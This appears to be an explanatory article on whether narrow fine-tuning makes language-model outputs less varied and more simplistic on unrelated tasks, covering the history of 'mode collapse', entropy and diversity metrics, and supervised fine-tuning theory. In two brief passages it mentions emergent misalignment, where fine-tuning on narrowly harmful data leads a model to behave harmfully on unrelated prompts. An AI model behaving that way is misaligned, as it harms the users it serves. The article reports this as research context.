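# Does Narrow Fine-Tuning Make a Language Model's Outputs Low-Entropy and Simplistic Across Tasks?

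## What the question asks

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model on a smaller, more selective dataset, after pretraining on a very large amount of general text. Companies and researchers fine-tune models to follow instructions, write in a house style, solve mathematics problems or answer questions in one field such as medicine. In narrow fine-tuning, the data come from one domain, task, format or source. This often works well on the inputs the designers had in mind. The question is whether it also makes the model's responses more predictable and simplistic on requests unrelated to the training data.

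Someone who asks for a single answer may never notice such a change, but it matters to a user who needs the responses to differ, such as one who asks for twenty story ideas or who runs a model fifty times on a hard problem and keeps the attempt that works.

### From probabilities to a response

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a simplified example with only four candidate tokens. After "So long and thanks for", "all" has a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. It stops when it draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

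Whoever runs the model can sharpen or flatten the probabilities without retraining. The network's raw output is a score for each token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Dividing the scores by a number called the temperature changes how spread out the probabilities are. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from 0.44 to 0.59, a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, and a temperature of 10 makes the four tokens almost equally likely. A comparison of variety before and after fine-tuning therefore means little unless the temperature is the same in both.

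The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. A model's output distribution is the set of probabilities of all possible responses to a prompt, and its entropy is low when a few responses have most of the probability. Because token probabilities multiply, small changes in them can greatly change the probability of a long response. A 100-token response comes up about once in 38,000 draws if each token has a probability of 0.9, but more than one time in three if each has a probability of 0.99.

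### What the training methods change

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses prompts paired with example responses. At each token of an example, training adjusts the network's weights to make that token more probable. Since probabilities must sum to one, the total probability of the other tokens falls by the same amount. The model can learn to vary its responses to one kind of prompt as widely as the examples do, but it learns to give uniform responses if the examples are all alike.

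Preference optimisation trains a language model on judgements of which response is better. In one pair that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the prompt asks what malaria is. The chosen response defines the disease, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. Training makes chosen responses more probable relative to rejected ones. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a separate reward model to these judgements, then train the language model to produce responses that score well on it. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs, as Stanford's *Appendix A. Guest Lecture* explains.

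Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) doesn't need example responses. The model generates attempts at a problem, a program checks them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that passed. In one such problem, the model must work out how much birdseed a man needs for three winter months at a cup a day. The answer is 90 cups. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, an unusual method that reaches 90 gets the same reward as the obvious one.

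Developers can combine any of these methods with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weight matrices and trains a small addition to them, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. According to course slides from Princeton NLP, LoRA matches or approaches the performance of full fine-tuning on most tasks. "Low-rank" describes the change to the weights, not whether the responses become more or less varied.

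### Five claims in one question

Suppose a furniture shop fine-tunes a general-purpose model on a few thousand of its own product descriptions. At least five different things could then happen, and somebody would call each of them collapse. The prompts and responses in the table are invented.

| Claim | Prompt | Responses before | Responses after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less variety on the trained task | Describe this oak table in one sentence. | One sample mentions the grain, another a family dinner, another the joints | Nearly every sample opens with "Crafted from solid oak" |
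| Less variety on other tasks | Suggest a name for a sailing boat. | Kittiwake, Second Wind, Marguerite, Late Again | Serenity, in 18 samples out of 20 |
| A learned format carries over | Why does the moon have phases? | A paragraph on sunlight and the moon's orbit | The same explanation, still correct, as a headline and a list of "key features" |
| Simpler responses | Why does bread dough rise? | Four sentences on yeast, sugar, gas and gluten | "Because of the yeast." |
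| New content, same variety | What could I do on Saturday? | A walk, the library, baking, a call to a friend | A spa day, a balloon flight, a cookery course, a concert |

Less varied descriptions of the oak table would be the least surprising result, since the shop's descriptions presumably resemble one another and the training rewarded resemblance. For the collapse to be general, the boat names would have to become less varied as well. That would be cross-task narrowing, a fall in diversity on tasks that were not in the fine-tuning data.

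In the moon example, twenty explanations with the same headline and bullet points share many words, so a crude word count will show a loss of variety even where the explanations differ. It can just as easily miss a loss of variety in content. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) found fine-tuned models whose samples used varied vocabulary to express nearly the same content. A claim that outputs are less varied therefore has to state in what respect.

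Suppose a model's suggestions for Saturday are as varied as before fine-tuning, but every one now costs money. The training has spilled over into these suggestions without reducing their diversity. The best-known spillover of this type is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrowly harmful data leads to harmful behaviour on unrelated prompts.

### Low entropy and simplicity

The bread example needs separate treatment because predictability and simplicity are different properties, though people tend to conflate them. If a model answers a request for a proof with the same intricate forty-line argument every time, its entropy on that prompt is close to zero, but its response is complex. Another model might, when asked for a colour, spread its answers evenly over a hundred one-word names. Each answer is very simple, but the entropy over final answers is about 6.6 bits, which is high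 for such a question.

The same distinction exists in information theory. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008) point out in *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* that entropy is a property of a source, whereas Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that prints an object and then halts, is a property of a single object. A source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most 1 bit, however complex the messages are. So a measured drop in entropy is not, by itself, evidence that the responses have become simplistic; establishing that requires examining the responses.

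Whether an output is simplistic also depends on the task. "Negative" is a good reply to a request for the sentiment of a film review, but it is simplistic if the user wanted to know what was wrong with the film.

### Kinds of narrowness

"Narrow" has at least as many meanings as "collapse". Most simply, the training data can come from a single domain. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a model on mathematics problems alone and then tested it on programming and instruction following as well. The data can also be limited to a single task, which may span many domains. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (2026) uses summarisation throughout, but trains on forum posts and tests on news articles. Finally, the data can cover many subjects but have only one response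 format, such as a single label or a block of structured data.

Training data can also be narrow in its source, which is easier to overlook. Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the data and checkpoints from each stage of training. One branch went through SFT on about 2.3 million worked solutions, all written by just two "teacher" models. Another used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources. A third group skipped SFT and applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, in most cases with rewards from one domain such as mathematics or code. The two-teacher SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity of meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, while the reinforcement-learning group kept 93%. Those two differ in both method and data, so the teachers alone can't explain the gap, but it is a good reason to treat a narrow subject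 and a narrow source as separate conditions.

Fine-tuning can also be narrow because it uses few examples. Jin and colleagues got similar performance with about 600 training problems and with 17,000, but entropy fell further with smaller training sets. They also compared randomly chosen sets with sets of the same size that a clustering method had selected to contain more similar problems. The more uniform sets gave lower entropy at all sizes but one, so the number of examples and their variety seem to matter separately.

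### Where the worry came from

The usual name for this worry, "mode collapse", comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, a generator turns random numbers into images while a second network learns to tell them from real ones. In *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues warned of "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many different random inputs to the same output. A mode is a peak of a probability distribution, and *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) traces the name to generators that cover only some of the peaks in the data. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) reported that complete collapse was rare but partial collapse was common. For example, a generator might produce several pictures of recognisably the same dog.

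People began applying the term to language models after *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post by janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI safety company Conjecture. The post compared OpenAI's base model davinci with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The fine-tuned model answered "are bugs real?" with nearly the same noncommittal paragraph each time, and many of its tokens had probabilities above 99%. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci gave fairly even probabilities, with a slight lean towards 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Raising the temperature did not restore variety. Little changed at 1.4, and the text became nonsense at 1.9.

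The question comes directly from an observation in *Mysteries of mode collapse*. Janus had the model write a comic story about a lawyer representing a chatbot, a prompt surely unlike anything in the fine-tuning data, and the lawyer kept walking out. Janus inferred that mode collapse itself generalises beyond the training distribution. The post also includes a secondhand anecdote about an OpenAI model whose developers trained it too hard to produce positive sentiment, after which all its stories ended up at wedding parties.

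The post's original title attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Eleven days later, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse* retracted that claim because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. A commenter cited OpenAI's description of the method, which was SFT on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. This did not rule out RLHF as a cause, because the highly rated outputs came from earlier fine-tuned models, and SFT on them might have copied narrowness already present in those models.

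In March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a follow-up from the same company, weakened the case further. The fixation on 97 was absent from text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and the base model did not consistently have the highest entropy over four prompts. Davinci also made the lawyer leave, at least at a low temperature, which is stronger evidence against the claim about unrelated tasks. Commenters objected that entropy per token was the wrong measure, since a model can have many possible next words at every step and still arrive at a wedding each time. They also pointed out that davinci was probably not the model OpenAI had started from. I put more weight on that last objection than on any of the examples, because without the true starting point we can't tell what the training changed. The term "mode collapse" has nevertheless stuck,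 and *Generative AI mode collapse* applies it to almost any loss of variety after such training.

### A test that could settle it

A decisive experiment would fine-tune two copies of one base model, one on data from a single domain and one on broad data. The two runs should otherwise match, including in training method, number of training tokens, typical response length and the people or models that wrote the responses. The experimenters would repeat each run with several random seeds, then sample many responses from the base model and the fine-tuned copies, at the same temperature, on tasks that appear in neither training set.

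If the broad claim is true, the narrow copy's responses to most of those tasks will be much less varied than those of both the base model and the broad copy, in meaning as well as wording, and they will also be less developed. If the narrow copy is about as varied as the broad one, the claim is wrong, even if the narrow copy has become repetitive in its own domain. If both copies lose the same large amount of variety, fine-tuning in general narrows outputs and the narrow data added nothing to the effect. If the narrow copy loses variety only on prompts laid out like its training examples, that would suggest it has carried over their format.

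Wrong answers count as variety, which complicates the scoring. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 83% of the diversity loss remained on a test of instruction following, but only 38% on a set of short programming problems. The rest of the loss came from fewer mistakes, so it is not a concern.

Karouzos and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that no existing study had separated the effect of the training method from that of the training data. Their own comparison does not fully separate them either, because the broad SFT branch began from the two-teacher checkpoint. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) has much of the right design, with single-domain and mixed-domain fine-tuning at equal token budgets and a benign mixture for comparison. But it concerns misalignment, and it uses only one seed for each single domain.

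The summarisation study comes closer to testing the claim about diversity. After SFT on forum posts alone, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.46 for diversity of meaning on news summaries, against 0.31 after SFT on mixed data. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the broad claim were true. But it is weak evidence against the claim, because the task never changed, the mixed data included news, and a model may simply produce more scattered summaries when the material is unfamiliar. The lowest score, 0.07, came after SFT on pseudolabels, which are summaries written by a model.

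## How entropy, diversity and simplicity are measured

The diversity scores for news summaries, from 0.07 to 0.46, are average distances between texts. Other studies report entropies, effective numbers of responses or success rates. A model can lose variety by one measure while gaining it by another. Some measures use the model's own probabilities. Others compare a few sampled responses, since probabilities alone don't show whether two differently worded texts make the same point.

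### Entropy of tokens, responses and answers

If p(v) is the probability of token v at one step of a response, the token entropy at that step is

h = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. Developers often track the average of h over all the tokens of many sampled responses, because the training software has already calculated the probabilities.

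Whole-response entropy applies the same formula to complete responses. For a prompt x and responses y,

H = −Σ p(y|x) log p(y|x).

The whole-response entropy H can't be computed by summing over every possible response because there are far too many, but it can be estimated by averaging −log p(y|x) over sampled responses. Yu, Li and Wu (2026) point out in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* that people use "policy entropy" for both H and the average token entropy. H equals the expected sum of the token entropies along a response, so it depends on length. Suppose fine-tuning changes a model's responses from 10 tokens with 0.5 nats of entropy each to 200 tokens with 0.1 nats each. The average token entropy falls by four-fifths, but H rises from 5 nats to 20.

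Answer-level entropy covers only the answer within a response, such as a number, a label or the ending of a story. The probability of an answer is the total probability of all the responses that arrive at it. If a model always answers 90 cups of birdseed but words its reasoning in fifty different ways, its whole-response entropy is high and its answer entropy is zero. Average token entropy can be misleadingly low. If the first 99 tokens of a response are certain and the last is a choice among four answers, the average is close to zero even if the four are equally likely.

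*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2024) found that SFT and reward-based training affected the diversity of token predictions differently from the diversity of the generated text. Experiments with RLVR have also found that token entropy and answer entropy can diverge.

### Collision probability and the effective number of responses

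Suppose a model has four possible answers to a question, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. The entropy falls from 1.28 nats to 0.29. Collision probability, written C, is easier to picture. It is the chance that two independent responses are the same:

C = Σ p(a)².

Before fine-tuning, C is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30. The effective number of responses is 1/C, the number of equally likely responses that would coincide just as often. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) divides the model's C by that of a target distribution to get the collision ratio R. An R above 1 means the model's responses repeat more often than the target's, and an R below 1 means they are more scattered.

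| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probabilities | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 |
| Entropy | 1.28 nats | 0.29 nats |
| Collision probability C | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Effective number 1/C | 3.33 | 1.13 |
| R, with the first distribution as target | 1 | 2.95 |

Two sampled answers match 88% of the time after fine-tuning, compared with 30% before. All these figures would be the same if the most likely answer after fine-tuning were wrong or had been the least likely one before.

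The exponential of the entropy is another effective number. Here it falls from 3.60 to 1.34, much like 1/C, but the two can differ widely when there are many rare answers. If one answer has a probability of 0.7 and thirty others have 0.01 each, 1/C is 2.0, the same as for two equally likely answers, while the exponential of the entropy is 5.1. It therefore helps to know the share of the most common answer as well.

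*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reports both figures for 750 responses by 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time". Of these responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the effective number of comparisons, by the entropy formula, was 6.2. But some responses offered several metaphors. When the researchers kept only those that committed to one, the effective number fell to 1.9, so the rule for what counts as an answer changed the result by a factor of about three.

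Exact collisions are of little use for long texts because two stories almost never match word for word. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also define C with a similarity score between 0 and 1 instead of an exact match, which makes C the expected similarity of two responses. For the trained task, they prove a bound on how far this quantity can be from the target's.

### Comparing sampled responses

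One way to compare samples is to count words. An n-gram is a run of n tokens. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) divides the number of different n-grams in a set of responses by the number expected from random draws. With U different n-grams out of T in total, and a vocabulary of V tokens, Karouzos and colleagues calculate

EAD = U / (V × (1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T))

and average it over n from 1 to 5. The denominator is there to stop longer responses from scoring lower merely because they repeat more words, but it corrects very little. For a vocabulary of 50,000 and a text of 1,000 tokens it is 990, only 1% less than T, whereas real text repeats common words far sooner than random draws would. EAD also combines repetition within a response with repetition between responses, so a model that gets stuck in loops scores low even if every loop is about something else. And like any count of words,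 it treats "Get a puppy" and "Adopt a young dog" as different suggestions.

Embedding distance is meant to measure how much responses differ in meaning. A separate neural network, often Sentence-BERT (SBERT), turns each response into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings should get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Karouzos and colleagues sample 16 responses per prompt and subtract the average cosine similarity of the 120 pairs from 1. Guo, Shang and Clavel (2024), in *Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models*, use the same average but halve the distance, so with the same embeddings, a set of responses that scores 0.4 by the first method would score 0.2 by the second. They also warn that noisy or irrelevant text can score as highly diverse.

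It's also hard to interpret a given distance. Schaeffer and colleagues found a median cosine similarity of about 0.11 for responses to different prompts, but 0.70 to 0.72 for responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, the threshold for convergence used by Jiang and colleagues, whose 2025 study introduced the term "Artificial Hivemind" for similarity among models. Pairs in the 2025 study exceeded 0.8 two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains, but a high cosine similarity is weak evidence that two responses make the same point.

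The Vendi Score converts embedding similarities into an effective number of distinct responses. To compute it for K responses, a researcher puts the cosine of every pair into a K by K table, divides the table by K, and finds its eigenvalues λ, which describe how the responses spread over independent directions. The score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). It is 1 if all the responses are identical and K if every two have a cosine of 0. But cosines can be high even between responses with different ideas, which lowers the score. Sixteen responses with sixteen different ideas would score only 3.9 if every two had a cosine of 0.7. Since the Vendi Score uses the same embeddings as the average distance, agreement between the two isn't independent confirmation, as Karouzos and colleagues acknowledge.

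Logical diversity uses a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, a model that judges whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of responses, the similarity is the probability of implication minus the probability of contradiction, averaged over both directions. The diversity score is one minus the average similarity, so it is near 0 if the responses imply one another, near 1 if they are neutral, and above 1 if they tend to contradict one another. This is useful for opinions, where two similar paragraphs may take opposite sides. In arithmetic, however, mistakes can raise the score. A model that answers 90 cups in one response and 92 in the next counts as more diverse, even though at least one answer is wrong. Karouzos and colleagues match sentences by their position, so two responses that make the same points in a different order may score as less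 similar than they are.

Computer code allows a more exact comparison. A parser turns a program into a syntax tree, which shows, for example, that an addition sits inside a loop. Karouzos and colleagues list the small subtrees of each program and calculate the share that two programs do not have in common. Skobelev and colleagues use the Zhang–Shasha distance, which is the fewest additions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into another. Both methods would treat a loop and a recursive function as different even if they do the same thing. They would also find little difference between "less than" and "less than or equal to", though that difference may decide whether the program works. Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, instead run the programs on a shared set of inputs and count two as equivalent if all their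 outputs match.

Researchers also infer diversity from pass@k, the chance that at least one of k responses is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For example, if one model solves each of two problems half the time, and another always solves the first and never the second, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With 16 attempts per problem, the first model reaches almost 100% and the second stays at 50%. Such a gap shows that the second model no longer generates solutions that would work. But a model that always gives the same correct solution has a perfect pass@k and no variety. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) adds diff@k, the number of different answers in k attempts, and reports it separately for problems that the model has not yet solved. Variety among wrong answers is useful there, because repeating a wrong answer can't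 solve the problem.

### One prompt or many

Researchers can apply most of these measures either to many responses to one prompt or to single responses to many prompts. Kirk and Mediratta, in slides on their research into RLHF and diversity, distinguish per-input diversity from cross-input diversity. Researchers measure per-input diversity by sampling several responses to each prompt, scoring each set and averaging the scores. They measure cross-input diversity by pooling responses to different prompts and scoring the pool.

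A model with one memorised response per prompt would have no per-prompt diversity, but its across-prompt diversity could be high. If a model instead ignored its prompts and chose at random from twenty stock stories, its stories would vary as much for one prompt as across prompts. That would be suspicious, because stories written for a lighthouse prompt and a bank robbery prompt should differ more than two stories written for lighthouse prompts.

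Cross-task narrowing is easy to confuse with across-prompt diversity, but measuring it requires a separate score for each prompt on the unrelated tasks. Pooling boat names with recipes and explanations of the moon would mostly measure how varied the requests are.

### Leaving out the errors

Wrong answers can account for much of a base model's variety. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, Karouzos and colleagues measured an average embedding distance of 0.41 between the base Olmo 3 model's programs, but only 0.12 between the programs that worked.

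To fix this, they calculate the distance twice, once over all 16 responses and once over the correct ones. The fall in the second figure is the part of the loss that fewer errors can't explain. This improves on the raw score, but the second figure can be calculated only for problems with at least two correct responses. A weak base model produces two correct responses mainly on easy problems, while the trained model also does so on harder ones, so the two models' averages may cover different problems. Skobelev and colleagues avoid a similar difficulty by checking their code results on the same problems before and after fine-tuning.

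Yu and colleagues separate errors from variety within the entropy itself. If p is the chance that a response passes the check,

H = H(pass or fail) + p × H(correct responses) + (1 − p) × H(incorrect responses).

Suppose a model is right half the time, with two equally likely correct responses and eight equally likely wrong ones. Its whole-response entropy is 2.08 nats, of which 0.69 comes from whether the response is right, 0.35 from which correct response it gives, and 1.04 from which wrong one. If training makes the model right every time, and both correct responses remain equally likely, the entropy falls by two-thirds to 0.69 nats. A similar calculation works for average token entropy. In the study's RLVR experiments, this was higher in failed attempts than in successful ones at the same questions, clearly so in 10 of 12 comparisons. Training that removes failures would therefore tend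 to lower the average even if the successful attempts stayed the same.

Shypula and colleagues measure effective semantic diversity, which is how many different, acceptable responses a user gets from a fixed number of samples. Suppose that in 16 attempts, a base model writes four working programs, all different, and a fine-tuned model writes 15 working programs of six kinds. The fine-tuned model's working programs are less varied, but the user gets six different working programs instead of four. In the study, preference-tuned models produced less varied valid programs, but so many more of them that their effective diversity was higher.

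The choice of score also matters. The simple version divides the number of distinct valid responses by the number of samples. A second version averages over pairs of responses, and its published formula counts a valid program and an invalid one as fully different. If eight of 16 programs are invalid and the other eight are identical, there is only one distinct valid program, so the simple score is 0.06, but the pairwise score is 0.53. The pairwise score can therefore rise because the success rate changed, without any new distinct valid programs.

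### How far the measures disagree

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) makes the largest comparison of measures, using 25 that cover meaning, vocabulary, grammar, structure and style. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity of meaning and of form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning, while a method that matched responses sentence by sentence reached 0.61. Embedding similarity had a correlation of only 0.14 with the ratings of form, which was not statistically significant. Differences in the use of lists (0.59) and in length (0.41) correlated much more strongly with those ratings. The researchers had edited some of the pairs to change their form while keeping their content, so meaning and form may be easier to tell apart in this test than in ordinary samples.

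Qiu and colleagues compared 18 models on 279 open-ended prompts, collecting at least 30 responses from each model to each prompt. They put every measure on a common scale, where 1 means responses from different models are as similar as responses from the same model, and 0 means they are only as similar as random pairs. Embedding similarity scored 0.91, overlap in wording 0.34, and the type of closing line 0.10. They conclude that different models' responses are similar in content but differ in wording.

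Part of this contrast comes from the scale. Random pairs mostly answer different prompts, so they are far apart in meaning but not necessarily in how they end. The raw distances are less striking, with responses from different models 74% further apart than responses from the same model by embedding, and only 12% by overlap in wording. The evidence on form is stronger. Different models' responses were about three times as far apart as a single model's in their closing lines, and about five times in their openings and use of headers.

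The trends over time, which the researchers measured with raw distances, are harder to dismiss. Among 15 models released from 2024 to 2026, the embedding distance between different models fell by 10.0%, while the sentence-by-sentence distance, which uses the same embedding network, rose by 9.6%. Responses from a single model became more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while different models grew further apart on 14 of 21. These models differ in size, design and training, so the trends don't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The researchers also followed two post-training pipelines, Olmo 3 and Tülu 3. The embedding distance between them fell from 0.252 after SFT to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, but their use of headers and their opening and closing lines diverged.

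Two calculations on the same embeddings can give opposite results. Schaeffer and colleagues compared metaphors on twelve topics. "Time" was the least diverse topic by the average distance between responses from one model. It was one of the two most diverse by measures of how many directions the responses varied in, because the small differences among the river metaphors pointed in many directions. Asking the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery raised one measure of the number of directions from 13.8 to 44.8, but the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a change that could easily be chance.

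All these measures can also miss patterns that a reader would notice. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, a 2026 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, found that stories became less varied in their emotional arcs and types of opening, even when models were trained with methods designed to preserve diversity. Earlier work had judged the success of those methods by words and embeddings. A set of stories could have different characters, places and vocabularies, yet all begin with a line of dialogue and move from grief to acceptance. The paper's preliminary diagnosis is that training amplifies preferences for such patterns that are implicit in the signal it rewards. A low score on a standard measure is therefore better evidence of narrowing than a high score is of variety, although the low score may still come from fewer errors.

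### Reference, temperature and sample count

A fall in diversity is always measured against a reference. In the worked example, the reference was the model before fine-tuning, which gave an R of 2.95. If people's answers to the question split 94%, 2%, 2% and 2%, R against people would be 0.34 before fine-tuning and 1 after, so the training would have corrected an excess of variety. Before further fine-tuning four instruction-tuned models, Skobelev and colleagues compared them with people and found both too little and too much variety. Three of the four gave more repetitive answers than survey respondents, with median ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than human programmers.

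For a task in the training data, those data are a sensible reference. The furniture shop's model should write descriptions as uniform as the shop's own, and only further uniformity would be a fault of the training. There is no such reference for boat names, so the natural comparison is with the base model. But a base model often needs worked examples in the prompt to produce an answer, and those examples affect its responses, so Qiu and colleagues treated their base models only as a rough reference.

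Human responses would show whether a loss of diversity matters to people. For example, a model that often describes time as a river may have collapsed, or it may simply resemble its sources, since the metaphor is an old human one. But human responses are hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts, but gave up on using them as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

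Sampling temperature also affects measured diversity. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the base model's recommended setting is 1.0. When they tested the base model at both settings, the lower temperature reduced embedding distance by 11%, EAD by 18% and logical diversity by 3%, far less than the 62% that two-teacher SFT removed. But the settings also differed in top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens up to a given total probability. The recommended setting used a top-p of 70%, while theirs used 95%. The stricter cut-off limits variety at the higher temperature, so the 11% probably understates the effect of temperature alone. Using the same temperature for every model isn't always fair either, since one that suits one model may make another incoherent. Shypula and colleagues report results over a range of temperatures, which is more informative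 than using a single one.

The number of samples can change a diversity score even when the model stays the same. If a model gives four answers with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, two samples contain 1.7 different answers on average, or 85% of the number of samples. Sixteen samples contain 3.8, or 24%. Averages over pairs don't have this problem, but they are noisy when there are few samples. If fine-tuning reduces the three less likely answers to a probability of 0.02 each, a set of 16 samples will contain none of them 37% of the time, and a researcher who looked at one such set would conclude that the model had only one answer left.

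### Measuring simplicity

Researchers have put much less work into measuring whether responses become simplistic. Length is the most obvious measure. A model that answered "Because of the yeast" in place of four sentences on bread would score lower, but so would a model that had learned to leave out padding. Qiu and colleagues include length, readability, vocabulary richness and word frequency among their 25 measures, but use them to calculate how much responses differ. They report an average difference in length of 1,511 characters between two models' responses, against 486 between two responses from the same model. These figures don't show whether training makes responses shorter. Karouzos and colleagues list average lengths by task to check that length does not explain their diversity scores, but those averages combine all 13 models.

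Compressibility is closer to the theoretical idea of complexity, known as Kolmogorov complexity. No program can calculate this for every text, but the size of the compressed file is an upper limit on it, apart from the fixed length of the program that unpacks the file. Neither Qiu and colleagues nor Karouzos and colleagues use a compression measure. Random letters compress worse than a good essay, so a large compressed size may be a sign of noise. Compressing twenty responses in one file mainly measures diversity, because repetition between responses shrinks the file. A test of simplicity would have to compress each response separately and compare texts of similar length, because compressors do poorly on short ones.

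When a problem can be solved in several ways, a researcher can count the methods a model uses. Yu and colleagues grouped correct and logically valid solutions by core strategy and took the exponential of the entropy over strategies. They divided the value after training by the value before to get the share of the model's strategic diversity that remained. They used a model to group the solutions and checked its groupings against people's. This is the best available measure of whether a model has come to rely on one approach, but it doesn't show whether individual solutions have become simpler, because that approach may be elaborate.

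Syntactic complexity could mean the depth of a sentence's grammatical tree, the number of clauses per sentence or, for code, the size of the syntax tree. Qiu and colleagues compare the frequencies of grammatical relations, and the code studies compare trees, but both measure how much responses differ from each other rather than how complex each response is. Longer sentences are also not necessarily better. A clear explanation of why bread rises may have simple grammar and still cover the yeast, sugar, gas and gluten.

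A response is simplistic when it lacks something the task called for, and none of these counts can establish that. The nearest existing tool is a checklist, which Karouzos and colleagues use on WildBench, a set of varied user requests. A language model scores each response with the help of a list of points for that request. They treat the score as a measure of quality, and it covers correctness as well as completeness. A checklist that covered only completeness, applied to unrelated tasks before and after narrow fine-tuning, would directly test whether the fine-tuning makes responses simplistic.

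## What theory predicts on the trained task

Suppose half of the furniture shop's descriptions of oak tables begin "Crafted from solid oak", 30% begin with the grain, and 20% begin with a family dinner. If the shop trains a model on them with SFT, the expected training loss is lowest when the model uses the three openings in the same proportions.

The reason lies in the loss function, cross-entropy, which is the average of −log q(y|x) over the examples, where q(y|x) is the model's probability of response y to prompt x. If p is the distribution from which the examples come, the expected loss has two parts:

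cross-entropy = H(p) + KL(p‖q), where KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y|x) log [p(y|x) / q(y|x)].

Training can't change H(p), the entropy of the data. As *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) explains, minimising the loss therefore means minimising the KL divergence, which is zero only if q equals p. A model that copies the shop's proportions has a cross-entropy of 1.03 nats. A model that uses "Crafted from solid oak" 90% of the time and each of the others 5% has a cross-entropy of 1.55 nats, so the loss penalises this collapse.

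Dropping part of the data altogether is costlier still. If a group of responses makes up a share a of the data and the model gives it a total probability of b, then

KL(p‖q) ≥ a log(a/b) + (1 − a) log[(1 − a)/(1 − b)].

For the family-dinner openings, a is 0.2. If the model gives them a probability b of 0.01, the excess loss is at least 0.43 nats. If b is 0.001, the excess loss is at least 0.88 nats, and it grows without limit as b approaches zero.

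Responses that are absent from the data have no such protection. When a is zero, the bound becomes log[1/(1 − b)], so a model that still gives 30% of its probability to openings the shop never uses has an excess loss of at least 0.36 nats. SFT pushes the model to lose that variety, however good the openings are.

A narrow subject therefore need not cause a collapse. Forty copywriters describing only oak tables could produce a high-entropy target, and a model that fitted it well would write varied descriptions. But a student model that perfectly fits a repetitive teacher will be just as repetitive, because, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes, SFT on a teacher's outputs minimises the same kind of KL divergence as SFT on any other data. Adding a second teacher helps little, since the entropy of an even mixture exceeds the two teachers' average entropy by at most log 2, or 0.69 nats, which at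 most doubles the effective number of responses. The large loss of diversity in Olmo 3's two-teacher branch fits this explanation, though confirming it would require a comparison with the teachers' own diversity.

### Why a finite dataset can miss the target

The argument so far assumes that the model learns the whole distribution behind the examples. But a fine-tuning dataset often has only one response per prompt, so the training target at each step of that response puts all the probability on the token in the example. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) calls this target one-hot. A model that memorised the dataset would have a lower training loss than one that had learned the shop's real range of openings. A model can learn that range only by treating similar prompts alike.

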